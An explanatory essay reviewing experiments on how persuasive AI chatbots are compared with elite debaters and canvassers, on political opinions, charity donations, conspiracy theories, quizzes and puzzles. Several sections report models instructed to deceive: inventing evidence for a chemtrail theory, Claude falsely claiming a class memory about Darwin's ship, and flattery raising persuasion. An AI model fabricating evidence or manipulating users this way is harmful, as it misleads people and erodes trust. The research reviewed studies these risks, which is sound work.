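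Averages could hide a few people who matched the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. The average person held between about 8 and 25 conversations, depending on the group, which is too few to measure one person precisely. The method therefore pulls every estimate towards the group's average, which would also lower the estimate for a truly exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

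The elite debaters also differed from one another by no more than chance would produce. If talent made a big difference in this kind of conversation, we would expect some of the 56 to stand out, so this is some evidence against the idea that much better human persuaders exist. It is weaker evidence about people like Clinton, because nobody in the study had that kind of reputation.

The AI's lead held on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among people who began by disagreeing, at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement compared with 3.7 at the 75th. Part of this difference must come from the limit of the scale, since a person who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points. In the first two experiments, slightly more listeners dropped out after being matched with a human than with an AI, but the AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions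 about who had left.

### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at chess and Go by studying programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers gave the returning debaters a tool built around the AI from the first experiment. The tool showed them the AI's instructions and let them talk with the AI. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, with notes on how far each listener's opinion had moved, and see what the AI would have written instead at any point. This removed one source of unfairness, because the AI had started with a strategy already tested on thousands of people, while the debaters had had no feedback.

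After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and contained more facts. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

When the researchers compared the debaters with the AI in the same experiment each time, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The table shows a smaller drop, from 4.6 to 4.1, because the 4.6 compares the debaters with the AI's average over all three experiments, while the 4.1 uses only the AI's result in the second. Part of the 1.9-point drop came from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment, since the debaters improved by less than that.

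Eight hours is a short course for debaters who had typically competed for nine years, and months of practice with feedback might do more. However, the AI's greatest strength was difficult for any person to copy because it involved writing a great deal very quickly.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to produce a 54-word reply. The AI began replying in under a second and wrote 294 words on average. Over six replies, a reader would wait nine and a half minutes for a debater and read about 320 words, compared with about 1,760 words from the AI.

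The second experiment therefore included an AI with a handicap, which had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word limit, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the new target is

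(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the debaters average 50 words, and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. Its target for the second half is then (50 − 30) / 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring its overall average back to 50.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without the limits, the same models were 4.2 points more persuasive, almost exactly their lead over the coached debaters. Even the slowed AI was probably better than an ordinary persuader, because it tied with the best-prepared human group in the study, whose effect was 2.8 points larger than the professional canvassers'.

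The handicap changed both the length of the messages and the delay, so we can't tell which mattered more. The shorter messages contained less information, about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners rated the slowed AI's arguments almost 12 points lower, and the amount they had learned fell just as much. But they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, with both ratings down by six or seven points. Some may have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences. Comparing an AI that sends short replies immediately with one that sends long replies slowly would separate these explanations.

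As *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* also points out, whether the speed limit makes the contest fairer depends on what we want to know. These models were about as good as elite debaters with coaching at using the same number of words. But a propagandist has no reason to slow an AI down, so the AI's lead without limits is the better guide to what AI adds to a text-based influence campaign.

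### Asking for money

People can agree with a policy in a survey without giving anything up. Earlier work had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. The AI's advantage could therefore have disappeared once listeners had to give something up.

The fourth experiment tested this with donations to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked with a canvasser, talked with Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral control conversation. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what donations achieve. After the conversation, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

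Listeners who talked with the AI gave an average of nearly 15 pence more than those who talked with a canvasser, a difference of 14.7 percent of the bonus. Accounts based on the June version of the study put the difference at 10.8 pence. More of the AI group gave something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

This time the canvassers had the cause they knew best, but they still had to type, and the request was unlike their normal work. The firm's past donors had given an average of about £36 each, presumably from their own money, whereas listeners in the experiment decided what to do with a pound they had just received. A skilled fundraiser's advantage may lie in overcoming a reluctance to give that hardly arises with such a small windfall.

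The researchers also asked listeners about seven ways in which their partner might have encouraged them to give, such as stirring their emotions or helping them plan the donation. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only the effects of donations. It may have used every technique better, or listeners who liked the conversation may have given high marks for everything, so these ratings are poor evidence about which technique worked.

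### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners about the same policies again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. They had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the same statistical models as before.

| Persuader | Effect at once, in points | Effect at the follow-up, in points | Share remaining |
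|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The AI kept more of its effect than the humans did, but its lead over them shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 points. That is little to gain from 14 minutes of each person's attention if the aim is to change what a population believes for years.

Most of the effect of a conversation seems to disappear quickly, while a small part lasts much longer. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4o, 36 percent of the effect remained after one month. If people had kept losing 64 percent of what was left each month, less than 1 percent would have remained after five months. In this study 15 percent remained, although the models and policies were different.

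After a median of four and a half months, participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus and could donate again. The researchers could not detect any remaining effect of the earlier conversation. The charity still keeps the first donation, and a vote likewise still counts if the voter later changes their mind.

### Typing to strangers who are paid to listen

All of these conversations took place in text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might be more persuasive in speech or face to face, where they can build rapport and their standing may help, but say that large recent studies give this idea limited support. Political messages persuade only slightly more on video than in text, and adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

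This reply is reasonable about the humans, but speech might also make the AI less persuasive. If its lead comes from sending text faster than people can type, the lead should shrink in speech, because listeners would struggle to follow an AI that talked much faster than a person. A debater speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would need 22 seconds to say what took 95 seconds to type. I therefore expect a much smaller gap in a phone call, although the researchers did not test this. Their result applies most directly to text messages and chat apps.

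Even in text, the website put the humans at a disadvantage, because they could not paste into the chat or start typing until the listener had replied. The researchers blocked pasting to stop people from sending AI-generated text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. A real campaign could let its staff send 300 words of prepared text with one click, which would remove much of the AI's advantage in speed. The prepared answers might fit the listener's objections less well, and the staff would still cost more than an AI.

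The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and the researchers note that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Someone may take a friend's word without hearing many facts because the friend has been right about things for years. Broadcasters and religious leaders have some of this trust with large audiences, so they may be harder for AI to beat than a debater in a chat window.

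Listeners received about £12 an hour, which probably made both the AI and the humans more persuasive, according to Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his commentary, which says that fourteen minutes of sincere engagement may be far more than most people give to opposing views in daily life. The researchers agreed in their June version that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

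The AI and the humans talked with the same kinds of paid listener, so payment can't easily explain why the AI won, but it could have exaggerated the AI's lead. A paid participant may read six replies of nearly 300 words each, while a voter reading the same text on a phone may stop after the first. The AI would then lose much of the advantage it gained from speed, while a human debater who sends two sentences at a time would lose less.

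### Opinions, and models that are no longer the strongest

By December 2026, stronger models than any in the study were available. Techdirt expects AI to become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. Extra speed is unlikely to help much, since the models in the study could already write faster than anyone reads. To be more persuasive, a newer model would have to choose better arguments or make fewer mistakes, and we don't know how much either would add.

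The choice of policies limits how far the study's results apply to propaganda. The policies were matters of opinion, such as whether Britain should admit more immigrants, and the debaters had picked them because they expected to find good arguments. An AI with a large store of facts can find plenty of true ones on either side of such a question. Stafford sees this kind of persuasion as good news because what people can come to believe will then depend on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. But the accuracy of the AI's claims in these experiments varied widely from model to model, and an AI that argues for a false conclusion has fewer true facts to use. The researchers did not test whether an AI would still beat a skilled human in that case.

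## Experiments in persuading people of false claims

The argument about propaganda depends on AI being able to make people believe false claims, and AI's success at changing policy opinions doesn't establish this. Three research teams have tested it directly, using conspiracy theories, quiz questions and science puzzles.

### Conspiracy theories that people half believed

Research on AI and conspiracy theories began with attempts to reduce belief in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked whether counterevidence from a chatbot could persuade believers to give up their theories. They also warned, MIT Sloan reported, that the same technology might lead people to adopt such beliefs. Costello and colleagues have since tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

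The researchers asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and to say why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. A language model checked that the answer showed real ambivalence. Participants then rated a one-sentence version of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who chose a number between 25 and 75 continued. A computer randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, so both AIs spoke to similar people whose ratings could move in either direction. The simplest design would have had an AI argue sceptics into a theory and believers out of it, but the two groups differ psychologically in many ways, so comparing their changes would have confused the effect of the truth with differences between the listeners.

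Because people chose their own theories, not all were clearly false. Common topics included the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks and the Moon landings, but also the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which nobody has disproved. The experiments therefore measure persuasion towards theories that mostly have weak support, which is close to, but not the same as, persuasion towards false conclusions.

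In most of the experiments, the experimenters told the AI to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could send up to ten messages or leave after two, and typically sent four or five. Those who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before they left.

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse a request. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by nearly 14 points when the AI argued for it and fell by about 12 when the AI argued against it. One participant was initially 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The AI described supposed classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air, and the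 participant ended at 99 percent, calling for people to stand up to those in power. Few people moved this far, but the average effect was larger than GPT-4o's effect on British policy opinions. The conversations also shifted belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned, up or down depending on which side the AI had taken.

In the second experiment, 814 people talked with the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The results were much the same as in the first: belief rose by about 12 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by about 13 when it argued against one. A third experiment added an instruction to use only true claims, which weakened the case for the theories far more than the case against them.

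The fourth experiment tested newer models on 1,272 people, again with permission to invent evidence. One of the four, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. The other three complied:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
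| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini at debunking them, but averaged across the three models, promoting and debunking had almost equal effects, at 20.1 points up and 20.3 points down. All of these effects are larger than GPT-4o's in the same direction. The models' greater capability may explain the difference, but so may the conversations, which lasted nearly twice as long, and the participants, who were about 47 years old on average instead of 59.

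None of these averages shows a truth advantage. In the first experiment, the estimates were precise enough to make an advantage of more than about one point unlikely, assuming ratings would not have changed without persuasion. The experiment had no control conversation to test this assumption, but ordinary drift in the ratings couldn't hide a large truth advantage.

### Large changes of mind, and what people would post

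Arguing for and against a theory changed ratings equally on average, but the sizes of individual changes differed. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their rating by 40 points or more, roughly twice the share among those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory more often produced small and moderate changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one almost entirely.

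Part of this difference may come from the scale. A person must start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. The people assigned to debunking started at about 55 on average, so somewhat more participants had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. I doubt this explains a twofold difference, and the same pattern appeared with the newer models. If the pattern holds up, truth does have an advantage in producing complete changes of mind, which are presumably more likely to affect what someone does.

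The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated whether each post supported or opposed the theory. After debunking, the proportion of people who would probably share a supporting post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share an opposing one rose by 22.2 points. After conversations promoting the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but chance could explain each of these increases.

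The AI changed beliefs about equally whether it argued for or against a claim, but it had much more effect on posting when it debunked. Debunking affected sharing more even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side. The researchers think people are careful about sharing something that may be false because it could damage their reputation. If so, a propagandist who converts someone in a private chat can't count on them to spread the story. But these were practice posts that nobody published, and people may be less careful when they feel they are among friends than when they are taking part in a study.

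### Who moved most, and how they rated the AI

To find out who was easiest to persuade, Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict a larger effect. They estimated how much a person's belief in the theory would differ after talking to an AI that argued for it rather than one that argued against it. This gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of people hardest to persuade and 39.1 for the quarter easiest to persuade.

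People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but people who used AI often were harder to persuade. Regular users may have seen chatbots make mistakes, in which case people might become more resistant with experience, but this kind of analysis can't establish that using AI caused the resistance. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference, but the topic mattered a good deal. The distance was 38.7 points for the theory that September 11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

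The findings conflict on whether participants preferred the AI that promoted conspiracy theories or the one that debunked them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the conspiracy-promoting AI higher for its arguments, for telling them something new and for being collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the AI complied, the debunking AI received the better ratings. Both results can be right only if participants in the later experiments strongly preferred the debunking AI. It would be worrying if people preferred an AI that misled them to one that corrected them, but it's too early to say that they do.

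### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Most quiz questions have a known answer, so they avoid the problem of theories that might be true. The quiz experiment in which AI outdid ordinary people by 7.6 percentage points also tested persuasion toward wrong answers. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues first reported it in May 2025 in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. A later version lists Liu as first author.

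The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, while others took it while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. Every question had two answers, and a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers with a partner therefore received both honest and dishonest advice from the same source, and knew only that the partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus on top of their £5 fee, so quiz takers who were misled could lose the bonus.

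Some questions were ordinary trivia, and some offered an invented alternative, such as "Shiamesh" as the name of a civilisation. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The AI lied fluently. For example, Claude argued against the true statement that Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. It told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, and said it remembered this from a history of science class.

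| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 points when it lied. People who answer 70 percent of questions correctly on their own have more room to get worse than to get better, which may explain why lying had the larger effect. When the researchers removed twelve questions that more than 90 percent of people had answered correctly alone, honest advice had the larger effect, raising accuracy by 15.3 points, while dishonest advice lowered it by 10.9.

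Odds are less affected by this problem than percentage points are. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.4 to 1 without advice, 4.7 to 1 with honest advice from Claude and 1.2 to 1 with dishonest advice. Honest advice roughly doubled the odds and dishonest advice roughly halved them, so on this measure their effects were about equally large.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when they argued for wrong answers than when they argued for right ones. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 percent when a human did. For right answers the figures were 88.6 and 85.1 percent, both high enough to leave little room for a lead. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show how an AI would compare with a skilled liar.

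Schoenegger and colleagues also examined the text of the chats to see why Claude was more persuasive than humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for a human, and used more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". The use of these words accounted statistically for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead. But another model, DeepSeek v3, used them even more and was less persuasive than Claude, so sounding certain is probably a small part of the explanation.

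The researchers tested DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up with 559 people, replacing the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, some of them true, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills. Honest advice from DeepSeek raised quiz takers' accuracy by 8.3 points, from 75.3 percent, and dishonest advice lowered it by 17.5 points. On the question types that both experiments shared, DeepSeek was no better than the earlier human persuaders at arguing for right answers, but it was better at arguing for wrong ones (34.7 percent versus 28.2 percent). Differences between the two groups of quiz takers may have contributed to this, since the humans had taken part in a different experiment.

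More encouragingly, Claude's influence declined during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly a point per question, nearly all of it on the questions where it lied. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments went along with it less often afterwards, 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6. Those who resisted a human did not show the same drop, which suggests that the cause wasn't simply that some people were stubborn throughout. People who caught Claude in a falsehood seem to have learned to discount what it told them next.

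### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* and found much less of it. Participants answered 30 puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. In one puzzle, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a canoe into the pool. Participants got about half of the puzzles right, no better than guessing.

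Each participant then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser built up a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants received accuracy feedback, meaning the website showed them the correct answer after each conversation. The experiment measured persuasion by how often participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer.

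The first two experiments used students at an American university, 123 with feedback and 128 without, and ended with a puzzle the student had answered with little confidence. The third used 420 students, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and ended with a puzzle the student had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. The AI, GPT-4.5, then argued for the wrong answer.

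| Student's confidence before the last conversation | AI's record so far | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Low | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| High | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| High | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48 percent of students to abandon a correct answer they had been almost sure of. An assistant with a perfect record persuaded 38 percent, but each group had only about 50 students, so the difference may be due to chance. The students seem not to have used the assistant's record at all. Those who weren't confident changed their answers about 90 percent of the time regardless of the record, though about 40 percent of them would have been expected to switch by chance anyway, compared with about 3 percent of the confident students.

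Feedback reduced the influence of the always-wrong assistant by more than half among confident students, but by less among unconfident ones. The unconfident students had seen the assistant fail four times and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still took its advice. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Someone who thinks an AI is merely bad at physics may still trust it on history, but probably wouldn't if they knew it was lying.

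Jones and colleagues summarise this as trust in AI starting high and falling with evidence of failure. I think this understates a danger in their results. Among confident students, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67 percent to accept a wrong answer when feedback had confirmed that record, compared with 38 percent when it had not. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance. So accuracy feedback protects people from an assistant that always lies, but makes them more vulnerable to one that lies only when the answer is important. A propagandist who controlled a generally reliable chatbot would benefit from people checking its everyday answers.

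The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers among 386 American adults, 263 of whom received advice, always with feedback. People took the AI's advice 83 percent of the time and the humans' 65 percent. The researchers describe this as greater trust in AI, but better arguments would produce the same result. The human advisers were other participants who often didn't know the answers themselves, and their messages were about a quarter as long. Nobody told the listeners whether their adviser was human. Nearly everyone who talked with the AI recognised it as one, but those who talked with a person were evenly split on whether it was a person or an AI. What they believed made no detectable difference to how often they agreed. Listeners rated the AI as more reliable, and a good record helped it much more than it helped humans. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90 percent of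 people after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one, while humans persuaded 51 and 45 percent.

These effects are far larger than those in the conspiracy experiments, partly because of several features of the design. The last conversation always began with a disagreement, which leaves the most room for change. Participants had no emotional stake in canoes and rocks and earned nothing for correct answers. The introduction described the persuader as an adviser, although it also told participants to think critically. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI would succeed with a political lie. The difference between the groups with and without feedback is more likely to carry over, because both groups shared these features.

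People who rated themselves as more expert in physics or probability solved more puzzles correctly on their own but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The AI was more persuasive when its first message included flattery, even after the researchers controlled for how much the listener had disagreed at the start. However, they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

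### When the truth has an advantage

The three sets of experiments used different measures, but they can be lined up by comparing how well an AI did on each side:

| Experiment | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4o | Belief moved about 12 points | Belief moved nearly 14 points |
| Costello and colleagues, average of Claude, Gemini and Grok | Belief moved 20.3 points | Belief moved 20.1 points |
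| Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Odds of a correct answer doubled | Odds of a correct answer halved |
| Jones and colleagues, unconfident students with feedback | 76% persuaded | 82% persuaded |
| Jones and colleagues, confident adults with feedback | 78% persuaded | 63% persuaded |

Only the last row shows an advantage for the truth, and that gap could be due to chance. For a firmer estimate, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the listener and its record could not distort the comparison. The truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50 percent confident and 17 points for people who had been 90 percent confident. Confidence protected people mainly when they were right. Between medium and high confidence, the AI's predicted success rate fell from 82 to 60 percent when the listener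 was correct, but only from 83 to 77 percent when the listener was mistaken.

This explains why Costello and colleagues found no truth advantage. They recruited people who were unsure, which made the comparison fair, but such people have little knowledge with which to test what they hear. The design also excluded firm sceptics, for whom truth should matter most. If the AI had argued for the theories to firm sceptics, it might well have done worse than it did at debunking.

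Conversation seems to make both true and false answers more persuasive, but it helps the true ones much more. Some students in the third puzzle experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. When they received no feedback and the hint disagreed with them, they accepted true hints 25 percent of the time and false hints 32 percent, which is about equally often. In conversation, students accepted the AI's answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and 48 percent when it was false. This is some evidence that conversation favours the truth more than broadcasting does, although a hint without reasons is a much weaker static message than a propaganda article.

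Some of the truth advantage comes from the AI rather than the listener. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 abandoned their position in 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which the answer was true. One puzzle accounted for nearly half of these cases. It asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half of its tenth-day size, and the AI struggled to defend day five when the answer is day nine. The newer model, GPT-5, never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, though the researchers had dropped the most awkward puzzles by then. Better models may therefore defend false answers more consistently, which would reduce this part of the advantage.

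Human advisers persuaded 65 percent of people when arguing for true answers and 33 percent when arguing for false ones, a larger gap than the AI's. They did worst when they argued for a false answer that they thought was false. Many people may be bad at defending something they don't believe. If so, propagandists can avoid this handicap by using AI.

### Firm believers, firm sceptics and checkable claims

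None of these experiments tried to strengthen a false belief that someone already held firmly. The usual measure would miss most of the effect, because such people already score near the top of the scale. But keeping supporters loyal or persuading them to act may matter more to a propagandist than winning over the undecided, and Costello and colleagues call studying this an important next step.

The confident students come closest to firm sceptics. An AI talked nearly half of them out of a correct answer, but their confidence was not well founded. Across the puzzles, 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Someone who is sure that astronauts landed on the Moon has usually heard about it from many independent sources for years, and may regard people who deny it as cranks. In the puzzle experiments, each additional ten points of confidence reduced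 the odds of persuasion by roughly a fifth, and I expect well-founded confidence to reduce them more. The DeepSeek quiz included the claim that a Hollywood studio staged the landings, but its overall figures combine such claims with trivia and finance.

The experiments also made it hard for listeners to check claims. Schoenegger and colleagues threatened to exclude anyone who searched the web, and Jones and colleagues removed 25 people who admitted consulting outside sources. These restrictions were necessary to measure the effect of the conversation, but in daily life anyone with a phone could look up the name of Darwin's ship in seconds. For claims that are so easy to check, the measured effects are closer to a maximum than to what would happen outside the experiment. The difference depends on how often people check, and they have less reason to when a chatbot has just given them a confident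 answer.

The accuracy feedback in the puzzle experiments shows what reliable checking might achieve. Participants received it immediately after each answer, from an authority they had no reason to doubt. Political claims are rarely checked so quickly or by such a trusted source. A fact-check may appear weeks later, from an organisation the listener distrusts, and some disputes never reach an agreed answer.

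Checking claims is hardest just after a dramatic event, when the facts are still coming out. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI reduced belief in new theories about events such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, although it had little corrective evidence to use. People who had received this debunking were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second attempt. An AI can therefore argue effectively for the truth without a large body of established facts. These experiments tested only debunking, so they don't show whether an AI could promote a false account equally well in those first hours.

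## Why many claims persuade, whether or not they are true

AI has persuaded people to accept policies, conspiracy theories, and both right and wrong answers, so its persuasiveness can't depend entirely on being right. The leading explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rail fares have doubled since 2010" counts as one whether or not it is correct, but an opinion such as "The railways should be public" doesn't. On this account, AI persuades because it can quickly produce many statements that seem to support its case.

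### Eight ways of arguing

The explanation began with the *Science* experiments on British policies, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. The first simply told the AI to be persuasive. Six others told it to focus on facts, tell stories, make moral appeals, use deep canvassing, show that similar people agreed ("norms"), or use techniques from debates in the British Parliament. The eighth described all the other strategies and let the AI choose.

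Across the three experiments, the information instruction had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. The third experiment, which used the strongest models, shows how the strategies differed:

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 points |
| Free choice of strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
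| Parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Plain | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Across all three experiments, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies.

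The norms instruction is the clearest exception. It produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction, which at 0.30 points per claim should have added more than two points of persuasion, but it persuaded people slightly less. The kind of claim therefore seems to matter as well as the number. Claims about how many people support a policy may be less convincing than claims about what the policy does.

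The researchers point out that stories and careful listening may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people find it less empathic than a human. So these results don't show that the methods are weak in general.

### How the researchers counted and checked claims

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 AI messages. A version of the model with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, giving a reason and links to its sources. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. To test this procedure, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked two professional fact-checkers to count and rate the claims in 198 messages. The correlation between the model's results and the fact-checkers' was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

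These correlations mean that GPT-4o ranked the messages much as the professionals did. They would be equally high if it had found twice as many claims in every message, so the figure of 0.30 points depends on what GPT-4o treats as a single claim. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so we can't tell from them how well the procedure worked on other models. The researchers also chose the messages to cover the full range from no claims to ten and from inaccurate to accurate, and such a varied sample tends to raise a correlation.

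### The same pattern among humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested the account on people in the later experiments against debaters and other human persuaders. They compared 13 conditions, which included four human groups and various AI models, among them the AI that had to write short messages slowly. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

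Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no detectable advantage over the humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so the AI wasn't ahead merely because it wrote more. Unlike Claude in the quiz experiment, the AI didn't sound more certain than the human persuaders, and it used fewer words such as "absolutely". Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th), as we'd expect if people were learning from it.

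Still, there were only 13 conditions, and the AI models and human groups differed in many ways besides how many claims they made. A model that can supply more facts may also produce better arguments and clearer explanations. The fit was just as close among the four human groups alone, but with so few groups, chance would produce a fit that close about 6 percent of the time.

### Does each claim change minds?

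Slowing the AI down is closer to a causal test, because the researchers randomly assigned listeners to the slowed or the normal version. The number of claims fell from about 37 to about 12, and the effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, it would have fallen by 7.5. Even if the missing claims caused the whole drop, each was worth only about 0.17 points. The slowed AI also wrote fewer words and kept people waiting, which could account for some of the drop, so the true figure could be lower.

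Comparing the slowed AI with the coached debaters raises a bigger problem. Coaching had increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many, at about the same speed and message length, yet the two were equally persuasive. If the logarithmic pattern from the AI's own results held for everyone, the slowed AI should have led by about 3.6 points, well above the confidence interval for its actual lead.

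When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues included the slowed AI in their analysis, they estimated that human debaters were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval just includes zero. Claim density can explain much of the normal AI's lead, but it doesn't account for whatever the debaters were doing better.

Even where more claims do cause more persuasion, this could happen in several ways. Each claim might move the listener a little. Alternatively, most claims might do nothing, while a persuader who makes many is more likely to hit on one that suits the listener. Suppose each claim has a 5 percent chance of being the one that works. The chance that at least one of *n* claims works is then

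1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 23 percent for 5 claims, 46 percent for 12 and 85 percent for 37. The benefit of further claims shrinks as the number grows, much as it seems to in the experiments. If this is the explanation, a persuader who knew which argument suited the listener could do without most of the others.

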